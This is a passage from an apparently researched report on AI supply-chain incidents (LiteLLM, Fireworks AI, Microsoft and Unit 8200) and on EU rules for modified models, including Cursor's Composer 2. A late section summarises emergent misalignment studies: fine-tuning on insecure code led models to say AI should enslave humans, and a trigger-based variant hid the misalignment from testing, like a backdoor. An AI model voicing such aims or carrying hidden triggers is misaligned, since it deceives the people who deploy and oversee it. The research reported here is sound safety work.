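Only LiteLLM could have stopped the attack at this stage. Cancelling the master key in May would have made the leak harmless. The company could also have given the tool a token with fewer powers, since a program that only proposes code changes does not need full control of the account. This would have limited the damage even if the master key had leaked unnoticed. In March LiteLLM had been careless about a risk from outside, but by October it had known about the specific problem for almost five months.

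Normally, an authorised engineer had to start a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, had to approve it. That week the company had relaxed the rule to let any two engineers publish a release, so that it could publish fixes more often. The attacker used one stolen identity to start the release and the other to approve it. Jensen and Wang note that someone with the owner's token could have removed the stricter rule anyway, but they think the attacker wanted to avoid conspicuous log entries. The stricter rule might therefore have produced an earlier warning, but it probably would not have stopped a determined attacker.

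Version 1.107.0 appeared on PyPI at about 11:40 UTC (4:40 a.m. in California) on 21 October. According to The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026), a researcher at the security firm Upwind reported it 26 minutes later. PyPI blocked it at 13:23. The Docker images stayed up for another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the people who could remove them.

The security firm Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads, according to Martin (2026) in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*. One company's build system may download the same package many times, so this figure doesn't measure the number of victims. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen logins for Amazon's cloud to see which AI models the logins could access. Criminals use such accounts to run AI services at the owner's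 expense. The cloud customer, not the host, is generally responsible for deciding what each login can access. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach linked to the release.

The March attack did not affect the official Docker images, but in October they carried the malware, so some users who had been safe the first time were exposed. LiteLLM says enterprise customers running its private release were unaffected.

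### What users could have done

Pinning an older version would have protected users in both attacks, but only while they stayed on it. Someone who upgraded at the wrong moment and pinned version 1.82.8 would have pinned the malware. Adding a fingerprint to the pin wouldn't have helped either. The Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *litellm supply chain attack and securing python dependencies* explains that the March malware was exactly the file PyPI was offering, so its fingerprint would have matched.

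A better precaution is to wait before installing new releases. An installer that ignored any release less than two days old would have skipped all three malicious versions, and LiteLLM promised after March to add such a waiting period for the packages it uses. If everyone waited, nobody would be there to find the malware, and it was an ordinary user who found it in March. In October, however, a security researcher gave the warning within half an hour. Security firms inspect new releases for a living and would presumably continue to do so if most users waited.

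A more serious objection is that waiting also delays repairs. LiteLLM argues that AI agents can help attackers work out a weakness from the published fix before users upgrade. In November it opened a private registry that distributes the most urgent fixes before the public release. Organisations without access to such a service must either wait and leave the weakness unrepaired, or upgrade immediately and risk installing malware. They could exempt urgent security fixes from the wait, but an attacker might then disguise malware as one.

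In release signing, a developer signs a release with a secret key, and anyone can then check that the release came from the holder of that key and that nobody has changed it since. In March the attackers uploaded their versions to PyPI without going through LiteLLM's normal release process. If LiteLLM had signed its packages and users' installers had refused anything unsigned, the malware would have failed the check, unless the signing key was among the secrets the scanner could read.

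In October, by contrast, LiteLLM said its own pipeline had "built, signed and published" the malware. A valid signature is evidence of where a release came from, but it can't show whether the right people controlled the pipeline. LiteLLM has since switched to a signing method that doesn't rely on a stored key, so thieves have one less thing to steal, but someone who takes over the pipeline could still use it to sign malware.

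A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software, with their versions and origins. It lets an organisation find out in seconds rather than hours whether it has installed a bad version, though it doesn't prevent an attack. Hours mattered in October because the attacker began using stolen logins the same day. The list has to include packages installed by other packages. Companies also need to keep a list for every build, because a server rebuilt the next morning may contain only clean versions even though the attacker already has its old passwords.

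Even a complete list of components would have missed software involved in this case. An ordinary bill of materials for LiteLLM would probably have left out Trivy, which the company used to check the program but did not ship as part of it. A list for Meta's products would not have included software running inside Mercor.

### "As is" and the Cyber Resilience Act

LiteLLM publishes most of its code under the MIT licence, one of the most common open-source licences. Anyone may use, change and sell the code, but it comes "as is", with no warranty, and the authors accept no liability for damage. Without terms like these, few volunteers would risk giving software away, because a hobbyist might be liable for a bank's losses. This argument is weaker for a company that sells an enterprise edition of the same program. Mercor's contractors also never agreed to these terms, even if Mercor did when it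 installed LiteLLM.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, in force since December 2024, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold in the EU. It divides the people and organisations behind open-source software into three groups. Contributors who add code to a project they are not responsible for have no duties, and neither do volunteers who publish software outside any commercial activity. Open-source stewards are organisations, typically foundations, that provide lasting support for free software intended for commercial use. They must have a security policy and cooperate with the authorities, but they cannot be fined. Manufacturers, who sell products under their own name, have the full set of duties.

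Article 13 of the Act requires manufacturers to exercise due diligence when they use other people's components, including free ones, so that these do not compromise the product's security. A manufacturer that discovers a weakness in a component must tell whoever maintains it and fix the problem in its own product. It must also draw up a bill of materials, but this only has to list the components that the product uses directly. A manufacturer could meet that minimum and still miss a copy of LiteLLM that was installed by another package.

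These duties apply from 11 December 2027. But the reporting duties have applied since 11 September 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. Manufacturers must warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a weakness in their product or that a severe incident has affected its security, and must send more detail within 72 hours.

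The October attack came less than six weeks after that date. If LiteLLM sells its enterprise edition in the EU, it is probably a manufacturer of that edition, but the attack hit the free one. The Act may also cover a company's free software, depending on how closely the software is tied to the company's business. The Commission issued guidance in July 2026 to clarify when open-source software falls under the Act. The Act covers products that companies put on the market, so it would not apply to a data supplier such as Mercor that only used LiteLLM internally.

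Due diligence may also have revealed little. On 8 September 2026, LiteLLM announced an updated SOC 2 report, an independent audit of its security controls. A careful customer who examined the company that month would have found the audit, signed images and a rebuilt release system, but would have had no way to find out that a key from May still worked. Due diligence therefore has to include preparing for a trusted component to be compromised, for example by giving the computer that runs it as few passwords as possible.

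Maintainers worried instead about their own liability. In April 2023 the Python Software Foundation, the non-profit that runs PyPI, warned that the first draft of the Act could make it financially liable for products containing its code, even though it had earned nothing from them. The separate category for stewards, who are exempt from fines, largely resolves that concern.

Many maintainers also expect that manufacturers will carry out their due diligence by sending questionnaires to volunteers. Companies already do this. In January 2022 a large company gave Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, 24 hours to answer questions about a flaw in Log4j, a program curl doesn't use. The Act places the duty to check on the manufacturer, and volunteers do not have to answer the manufacturer's questionnaires. A company can offer to pay them for answers or inspect the code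 itself.

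## Cloud services: the Fireworks AI breach and Microsoft's cut-off of a customer

Anyone who installs LiteLLM can read its code and choose where to run it, but cloud customers can't inspect or move the machines they rent, which stay in the host's buildings and are maintained by the host's staff. Most AI developers accept this because buying the equipment would cost far more. Training a large model takes thousands of specialised chips, a fast network to connect them and storage for the data, often for months. Running the finished model takes fewer chips at a time, but they have to be available for as long as the product has users. Some hosts also manage the training software, and others sell access to a model that is already running.

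### Shared responsibility

Hosts call the way they divide security work with their customers "shared responsibility". In Amazon's version, the company handles security "of" the cloud and the customer handles security "in" the cloud. The boundary depends on how much the customer buys ready-made. The firm that built the triage assistant, for example, could rent at any of three levels:

| What the firm rents | The host's duties | The firm's duties |
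|---|---|---|
| Bare machines | Guard the buildings, maintain the chips and network, keep customers' machines apart | Update the operating system and all other software, protect logins and data, watch for intruders, test the model |
| A managed training platform | The same, and also update the operating system and training software and keep customers' jobs apart | Check the training data, decide who may log in, protect any keys it gives to a training job, test the model |
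| A finished model behind an interface | The same, and also protect the weights, run the model and look for misuse | Protect its own key, decide which patient data to send, write the model's instructions, check the answers |

The customer has fewer duties further down the table but keeps some at every level. The firm, not its host, has to decide which employees need a login and whether patients' notes should be in the system.

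The customer also sees less at each level. A firm that rents bare machines can inspect its own disks, but a firm that sends notes to a finished model cannot check whether the host keeps copies and has to trust the contract. Shared responsibility covers only the work of preventing a breach. Other parts of the contract determine who bears the loss if one happens.

### October 2026: the host that held its customers' keys

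Fireworks AI is a Californian company that runs open models for other businesses. When Fireworks (2026) announced a funding round in July that valued it at $17.5 billion, it named Uber as a company that used its platform to train and run custom models. Uber asks new drivers to upload a photo of their driving licence to prove who they are. Some of these photos were in a cloud storage area that Uber had set up for Fireworks' work.

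On 6 October Fireworks found that someone was using its internal credentials without permission, and it began to shut the intruder out. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) compares the companies' notices with Uber's filings to state regulators. The filings show that the intruder used compromised credentials to reach Uber's data on 7 October, a day after Fireworks noticed the problem. Fireworks told Uber on 9 October, and Uber cut the connection. By 13 October Uber had established that the intruder had reached personal information. Uber sent letters to drivers and notified state regulators on 10 November, almost five weeks after the theft.

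The first reports understated the breach's size. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) had figures for only three states, totalling 7,870 people. CyberSec24's *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's License Records* (2026) gave Uber's total as 149,346. The intruder obtained names, home addresses, dates of birth and licence numbers as well as the images. Uber said on 10 November that it had found no misuse of the information.

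Fireworks was itself a customer of another cloud company. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports that on 23 October criminals attacked that company, which ran some of Fireworks' research machines, and the next day used it to reach Fireworks' development machines and more customer data. Fireworks attributes the attacks to a group that resells stolen access to language models. According to Yang (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, Google and its security firm Mandiant warned in November that theft of such access had left some companies with unexpected bills of more than $100,000 in a single day.

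Like Uber, the AI code editor company Cursor was harmed. It had given Fireworks a key to a store of records from its coding agents. Passwords left in some of those records led to a tampered extension, which Cursor's marketplace offered for about 11 hours on 29 October. David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all the customers' losses.

Notion, which makes software for notes and documents, learned in stages how the breach affected it. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) explains that on 2 November Fireworks reported the theft of a small dataset, which turned out to contain only artificial test data. Notion disconnected from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted its data there on 4 November. Two days later, Fireworks warned that the intruders might have taken customer data after all. The stolen files included transcripts of chats with Notion's AI,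 though fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces were affected and most of the transcripts did not identify anyone.

Those transcripts should not have been there, because Fireworks had promised in its contract to keep none of Notion's data, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet*. But Notion discovered during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". Fireworks says that its service for running models keeps nothing by default and that it found no evidence of leaked prompts or answers. Both companies' accounts could be true if another part of Fireworks' system kept the chats. Notion could not have checked this from outside, and it had already obtained the promise that a careful customer would ask for.

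### Who could have stopped the theft from Uber

Shared responsibility normally concerns a customer's data on a host's machines, but in this case Fireworks, the host, held a login to Uber's own storage. Accounts differ over who was responsible for securing that storage. Oversight Institute's *Uber Breach Reveals Third-Party Cloud Security Risks* says that Uber's cloud security team managed it, while a former driver claims in a lawsuit that Fireworks was responsible for controlling access to it. Both could be partly right, since Uber could have run the storage while Fireworks looked after the login.

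Fireworks knew about the intruder first. If it had cancelled every key to its customers' storage on 6 October, or warned those customers the same day, Uber's data might have been safe. If Fireworks did not yet know which keys the intruder had, that was a reason to cancel all of them. Aqua's slow replacement of its keys after the Trivy theft had shown the danger of not doing so. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got its internal credentials, so it is unclear how easily it could have prevented the original break-in.

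Uber had switched on alerts for the storage, but none went off. According to the lawsuit, Uber said this was because Fireworks had validated the credentials and the data was moving along routes Fireworks allowed. David recommends restricting a supplier's key to certain networks, which is sensible but would not have helped if the intruder was working from inside Fireworks' systems. An alert for unusually large downloads might have caught the theft. Uber could also have limited the damage by giving Fireworks fewer licence images, or by deleting each one once Fireworks had finished with it. Stolen keys can also be useful to thieves for months. Autodesk notes that in August researchers found logins on the dark web that had been taken through LiteLLM in March.

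Michal Komorski, a former driver from Illinois, sued Fireworks on 17 November. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Sued Over Uber Driver Data Breach* (2026) describes the complaint, in which he accuses Fireworks of negligence and of profiting unfairly from poor security. He wants to represent everyone in the United States whose licence information the intruder reached. He is also suing under an Illinois law on the use of licence data, which allows at least $250 for each violation. At one violation per driver, every 4,000 Illinois drivers would add at least $1 million.

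Komorski sued only Fireworks, a supplier that most drivers had probably never heard of, whereas Mercor's contractors sued the company they had dealt with. Komorski may have left out Uber because its agreements with drivers have long sent disputes to private arbitration, which would make a class action against it difficult. If so, the choice of defendant is little evidence of which company was more at fault.

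### What the contract pays

A customer that loses money through a host's mistake can seek compensation under the contract, but the contract usually caps the amount. Amazon's standard customer agreement limits each side's liability to what the customer paid, in the 12 months before the problem, for the service that caused it. Google Cloud's standard terms also use 12 months of fees, but count everything the customer paid under the agreement. Both exclude lost profits and make exceptions to the cap, including one for indemnities.

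Suppose a small lender pays its host $120,000 a year, of which $30,000 is for storage. The host carelessly exposes the storage, and the lender loses $2 million: $1.2 million in lost business, $500,000 for investigators and letters to customers, and $300,000 to settle claims. The exclusion for lost profits rules out the $1.2 million. Of the remaining $800,000, the lender could recover at most $120,000 under Google's formula (6% of its total loss) or $30,000 under Amazon's (1.5%). If a thief instead got in with a password that the lender had failed to protect, the lender would probably recover nothing, because protecting the password was its own duty.

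Hosts have a reasonable argument for these caps. They sell the same storage at the same price to a school and a bank, and usually don't know what either keeps in it. Without a cap, every customer would pay for the risks of the most exposed ones. The lender knows what its data is worth and can buy insurance, and a large customer can often negotiate a higher cap for data breaches. But the cap also gives the host less reason to spend money on security, because the host bears only a small part of the damage.

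For copyright claims, however, several hosts offer an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer that is sued and to pay any resulting damages. Microsoft announced one in September 2023 for customers sued over the output of its AI products. Google followed a month later with one that also covers claims about its training data. Customers must meet conditions such as leaving safety filters on and not deliberately trying to copy protected work. The indemnities generally cover the host's own AI products, so a customer that downloads an open model and runs it on rented machines would not normally be covered.

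The lender could therefore recover all of a $2 million copyright judgment over a chatbot's answers, but only $120,000 of the losses from a $2 million data breach. This is partly because the host, not the lender, knows what went into its model and can filter what comes out. The host also had a commercial reason to cover copyright claims more fully, because fear of copyright lawsuits was putting customers off buying generative AI.

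A cap binds only those who agreed to the contract. Komorski never signed a contract with Fireworks, so a cap in Uber's contract would not limit what the court could award to drivers. The cap could still matter if either company later tried to pass some of its costs to the other.

### What Microsoft could see

Customers in the Fireworks case could not see enough of their host, while in 2025 Microsoft was a host that could not see enough of a customer. That August the Guardian, working with the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, the Israeli military's electronic surveillance agency, was using Microsoft's cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls made by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank. Much of the data was in the Netherlands.

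Microsoft had already reviewed the military's use of its technology once. In May 2025 it said that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its products to harm people in Gaza, but that it could not see what customers did on their own servers. After the August report it hired an outside law firm to look again. The investigators studied Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. They did not open Unit 8200's files, because Microsoft treats customers' content as private.

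On 25 September Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, announced that the records supported parts of the Guardian's report, including details of the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and how much storage it was using in the Netherlands. Microsoft disabled specific subscriptions used by one unit but continued its other work for the ministry, including cybersecurity.

So a host can learn a lot about a customer without reading its files. It knows who pays, how much storage they use and where, which AI services they run, and what they ask its engineers for help with. None of this would show that a particular file was a recording of a Palestinian's phone call. The journalists learned that from leaked documents and from people inside the unit and Microsoft. But Microsoft had held the records that supported their report all along, so part of what happened was beyond its accountability horizon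 because it had not looked hard enough.

In June 2026, Microsoft announced stricter human rights checks on military and security customers worldwide and new ways for employees to raise concerns, according to Adelson (2026), in *אחרי הסערה סביב צה"ל ו-8200*. The new channels may matter more than the checks, because employees who work with a customer can notice things that would not appear on a bill.

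Campaigners think Microsoft has not gone far enough. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) describes a second warning that a coalition of legal and human rights groups sent in December. The coalition argues that the company's remaining Israeli contracts are probably contributing substantially to violations of international law, though this is not a court's finding. The dispute shows that a partial cut-off is difficult, because once Microsoft had admitted that it could investigate one unit, it became harder to claim ignorance about the others.

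### Should hosts have to check their customers?

The best argument for making hosts check their customers is that there are few hosts and they can act quickly. Unlike a developer that has released a model's weights, a host can end a customer's access in minutes. Training an advanced model also takes so many chips that the customer is easy to notice. In 2023, Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a "know-your-customer" scheme for cloud companies. It would apply only to customers that rent enough computing to train the most capable models, so nearly all others would avoid the paperwork.

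However, customers pay hosts to keep their data private, and a hospital would not want its host reading patient records to look for crimes. Checks can also lead customers to switch hosts. According to the Guardian, Unit 8200 moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the August report, and sources said it planned to use Amazon instead. A rule that applied to every large host would reduce this problem, although a government could still build its own data centre.

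The US has focused on identifying customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write rules requiring American hosts to verify the identity of foreign customers. The department proposed them three years later. Hosts would have had to collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and identify the real owners of companies that rented from them. They would also have had to report foreign customers that were training large models capable of helping with cyberattacks. The department had not finished the rules when the Biden administration ended. In January 2025 Trump revoked the later order on which the reporting duty was based, but not the 2021 order.

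In May 2025 the department instead issued guidance under existing export controls. It warned hosts that they may need a licence if they know a customer will use advanced chips to train a model for certain purposes, such as Chinese military intelligence, and it listed warning signs.

Identity checks would have made no difference in either case, because Microsoft knew its customer was the Israeli defence ministry and the intruder at Fireworks used a legitimate company's credentials. Such checks are useful against a buyer who hides behind a shell company, and for very large orders they seem worth the modest cost. To catch a known customer misusing a service, a host has to look at how the customer uses it. Microsoft's review suggests a reasonable limit, which is that the host examines its own records when there is a credible complaint but does not open the customer's files.

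A supplier can also be penalised for setting limits on use. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, asked the US government for assurances that it would not use the models for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a supplier out of defence work. In March 2026 a federal court in California blocked a parallel designation under another law, finding that it was probably unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But in September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

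## Building on another company's model: Cursor's Composer 2

The American company Cursor sells a code editor with AI agents that write and change software. It has relied heavily on models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which sell competing tools. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) explains that this reliance left Cursor little freedom to set prices. In March 2026, Cursor released Composer 2 and presented it as its own model. The same day, a user found evidence that Cursor had made it from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI whose weights anyone can download.

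The case involves no known injury. But Cursor had retrained Kimi so heavily that it was hard to say whose model Composer 2 was. The European Commission has a numerical test for deciding this.

### How Cursor changed Kimi

Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion of them for any one piece of text. According to the *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor chose the model by testing how well candidates predicted Cursor's code, what they knew about programming and how well they kept track of a program's state. It also considered how efficiently they would run, and none of these criteria concerns safety.

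Cursor then trained the model in two phases. It first gave Kimi a large amount of additional text to predict, mostly code. The second phase was reinforcement learning. The model attempted realistic coding tasks several times in a copy of Cursor's editor, and Cursor scored the attempts and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely. This phase could change every weight in the model.

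The training also produced behaviors that Cursor had not intended. At one stage the model began leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments, or stopped using any tool except the command line. Cursor watched for these behaviors and sometimes changed the scoring to discourage them. Moonshot could not have caught these problems because they arose during Cursor's training.

The finished model scored 61.3 on Cursor's own test, against 44.2 for its predecessor. The Decoder reports scores of 58.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and 63.9 for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Cursor built the test from its own engineers' work, so the test may favour a model trained for the same kind of work.

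### What Cursor left out

The user had posted a screenshot of technical data from Cursor's service that pointed to Kimi. techbird365's *Cursor Admits New AI Coding Model Is Built on Moonshot's Kimi* (2026) quotes the reply from Lee Robinson, who runs developer education at Cursor: "Yep, Composer 2 started from an open-source base!" Robinson added that the base accounted for only about a quarter of the computing used for the final model. Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger admitted that the company should have mentioned Kimi in its announcement.

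In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Moonshot congratulated Cursor and said that Cursor used Kimi through Fireworks AI as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". Fireworks provided the platform for both the reinforcement learning and the finished model. A breach at Fireworks later that year exposed Cursor's records.

It is less clear whether Cursor owed Moonshot a public credit. Kimi's licence is the MIT licence with the added condition that a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K2.5". Cursor had announced in November 2025 that its annual revenue exceeded $1 billion, which is more than $80 million a month. But a rights holder can give a commercial partner different terms, and Moonshot did not say in its statement whether it had waived the credit. The missing name therefore doesn't prove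 that Cursor broke the licence.

Cursor knew which model Composer 2 was built on, and could have avoided the trouble by naming it in its announcement. Its customers didn't know, and some had practical reasons to care. A company that bans Chinese models would not have known to block Composer 2. If a researcher found a flaw in Kimi, Composer's users would not have known that it might affect them too.

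Users were the first to hold Cursor to account, followed by Congress. In November 2026 two House committees published a report on the spread of Chinese models through American companies. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anysphere, the company behind Cursor, told the committees it planned to explore phasing out such models "because of geopolitical risk". SpaceX had completed its purchase of Cursor in August. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Cursor had also begun training new models from scratch. This would end its dependence on Moonshot.

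### The Commission's one-third rule

Under the EU AI Act, the provider of a general-purpose model (one that can do many different tasks) must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. But the Act does not specify when a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) fill this gap. They treat the modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (roughly, the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicator of such a difference is that the modification took more than one third of the computing used to train the original. A separate rule covers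 companies that change the purpose of a high-risk system.

The new provider's duties normally cover only the modification. It must document what it changed, and its copyright policy and data summary need to cover only the data it added. But if the original was already a systemic-risk model, the new provider must also test the new model for dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Commission's reason is that the original developer cannot reasonably foresee what such a large modification will do.

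If a modifier cannot find out or estimate how much computing the original model took to train, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. For a systemic-risk model, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²². The fixed threshold can be much stricter than the normal rule, so a modifier has a good reason to ask for the original figure. For example, if a general-purpose model without systemic risk took 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, the normal threshold would be a third of that, or 2 × 10²⁴, which is about 60 times the fixed one.

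The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them and may revise them as practice changes. The European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave the one-third figure in April 2026, and says modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances". The Commission's AI Office has answered further questions about modified models, and CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act* mentions no change to the threshold. The office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026 and sent model providers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

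### Applying the rule to Composer 2

Robinson's figure is enough for a rough calculation. If the base accounted for a quarter of the total, Cursor's training accounted for the other three quarters, which is three times the original computing and nine times the Commission's threshold. More generally, a modifier crosses the threshold once the base makes up less than three quarters of the total:

| Base model's share of total computing | Modification as a multiple of the original | Above one third? |
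|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.11 | No |
| 75% | 0.33 | Exactly at the threshold |
| 25% (Composer 2, from Robinson's figure) | 3 | Yes |
| 15% (Composer 2.5) | 5.7 | Yes |

The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks* is the source for the last row. It reports that the next version was also built on Kimi K2.5, and that Cursor's own training accounted for 85% of the computing for that version.

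The result for Composer 2 is an inference from a rounded number in a social media post, and Robinson did not explain what the number included. Reinforcement learning uses a lot of computing to generate attempts, and for ordinary models the Commission counts only computing that contributes directly to changing the weights. But even if just over a ninth of Cursor's computing counted, Cursor would still be above the threshold.

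Cursor's better argument would be that Composer 2 is not a general-purpose model. The Commission excludes models that can do only a narrow set of tasks well, such as transcribing speech, and Cursor says it specialised Composer entirely in coding. That argument seems weak because Composer 2 also answers questions, writes plans and analyses data, and especially since the Commission counts code as a kind of text.

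If Composer 2 is a general-purpose model, Cursor may have to do more than document its changes. The Commission's guidelines estimate the computing used to train a large language model as 6 × the number of weights × the number of tokens (words or pieces of words). Moonshot reported training Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens and then K2.5 on about 15 trillion more. With 32 billion active weights, that gives about 5.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, below the 10²⁵ threshold above which the Act presumes systemic risk. If this is a quarter of Composer 2's total, the total is about 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is above the threshold.

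On these rough numbers, Cursor would have turned a model below the systemic-risk threshold into one above it. The formula is meant for models that use all their weights at once, so applying it to Kimi's active weights is an approximation. Cursor could also try to convince the Commission that Composer 2 is not among the most advanced models. Still, the calculation suggests that a company could become subject to the Act's heaviest duties for models without training one from scratch.

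### Six thousand examples of insecure code

The one-third rule assumes that more computing means a bigger change. That is reasonable for a project like Composer 2, but much smaller modifications can also change a model drastically.

Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied it with a security hole, without mentioning the flaw. The examples contained nothing about violence, politics or AI. The researchers then asked the model open questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Another model scored how far the answers departed from human values.

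On eight questions chosen to show the effect, the fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For example, the fine-tuned model suggested that AI should enslave humans and gave dangerous advice to someone who was bored. On a broader set of questions that the researchers had fixed in advance, its rate was about 6%. The version of the study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports rates as high as 50% in some models.

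*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and that it did not appear when the training code was secure. It also disappeared in a second control, where the code was just as insecure but the user had asked for it for teaching purposes. The effect seems to have depended on the assistant quietly giving users something harmful, since insecure code alone did not cause it.

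In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger. It then gave misaligned answers to about half the questions when the trigger was present and almost none when it was absent. A company that bought this model and tested it without knowing the trigger would probably have found nothing wrong, as with the backdoors planted in training data.

The fine-tuning used very little computing. If each example had 500 tokens, the whole set would have had 3 million. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens. For a model of the same size, computing is roughly proportional to tokens, so the fine-tuning would have used about one six-millionth of the original amount. The Commission's threshold would be about two million times higher than that.

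Later work made the effect easier to produce. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) replaced the code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and reckless tips about extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by some of the same researchers, found that training tends towards general misalignment because this fits the examples more efficiently and stably than learning to give bad advice on one subject. The researchers could keep the misalignment narrow only by penalising changes in behaviour on other subjects.

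Small amounts of training can also repair a model. OpenAI researchers reported in 2025 that a few hundred harmless examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. But somebody has to notice the problem first, and the company that did the fine-tuning is in the best position to do so. The base model's developer may never see the new data. But if the fine-tuning is done through the developer's own online service, as when Betley and colleagues modified GPT-4o, the developer keeps the weights and can inspect the data or test the result. The Commission says that control over the weights may help to decide who made a modification.

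### Measuring the change directly

One defence of the one-third rule is that it only decides who has to write documentation. The guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a company below the threshold can still be liable for what its model does. A very low threshold would also impose paperwork on thousands of students and small firms whose changes are harmless. But under the present rule, a company that makes a small but dangerous change does not have to document it as a model provider.

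An alternative is to measure how much the model's behaviour has changed. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, proposes two ways to do this. The first scores the original and modified models in four broad areas of ability and adds up the differences. If the scores change from 4, 4, 3 and 3 to 4, 5, 3 and 5, the total change is 3. A regulator could treat a modified model as new if its total exceeded a chosen threshold. The second compares the two models' answers to individual test questions, which picks up narrower changes but depends heavily on the choice of questions.

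Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer the first method because general-purpose models are supposed to be good at many things. But that method could miss the models that Betley and colleagues made, which were still capable but had become willing to do harm. Pacchiardi and colleagues acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its abilities stay the same, and they suggest also measuring tendencies in future work.

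The paper also warns against assuming a link between computing and behaviour without testing it. Removing a skill from a model is much easier than adding one, so the same amount of computing can have very different effects. It proposes experiments that would vary the size of common modifications and measure the effects. Until someone runs them, one third is a convenient threshold with little evidence behind it. A sensible compromise would be to keep that threshold for the full duties but require anyone who sells a fine-tuned model to run a short set of safety tests before and after fine-tuning.

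### What gets lost along a chain of models

Composer 2 was one step from Kimi K2.5, but many models are several steps from their original base. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) built family trees from the information supplied with 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. They found that documentation tended to get shorter with each generation and rely more on templates and automatically generated text. Licences often became more permissive, even where the original terms did not allow it.

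Licence terms also get lost when models go into products. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traced models into software projects and found that 35.5% of the moves from model to project replaced restrictive licence terms with permissive ones. A developer at the end of such a chain might comply with the licence it received and still break the original. The attribution clause in Kimi's licence could disappear in the same way.

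Even models near the start of a chain can have poor documentation. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024) examined 32,111 of the descriptions that accompany models on Hugging Face and found that the sections on limitations and evaluation were among the most often left blank. The AI Act does not fully solve this, because it exempts developers of many free and open models from writing documentation for companies that build on them. The exemption does not cover systemic-risk models, and developers who use it must still publish the weights and basic information about the model's design and use.

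The one-third rule also has a weakness in long chains. Suppose five companies modify a model in turn, each using 30% as much computing as went into the version it received. The last version has taken about 3.7 times as much computing as the first base model. If each company compares its work only with the version it started from, none of them crosses the threshold. The guidelines refer to "the original model" but don't define which model that is in a chain. Comparing every version with the first base model would fix this, but the last company might then become responsible because of changes that others had made.

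A regulator would need to know the whole chain to apply either interpretation. Family trees like the one Laufer and colleagues built depend on uploaders declaring which model they started from, and they cover only models uploaded to the site. Cursor did not release Composer 2's weights, so the public learned about the link to Kimi from a screenshot.

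## Changing a model already in use: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

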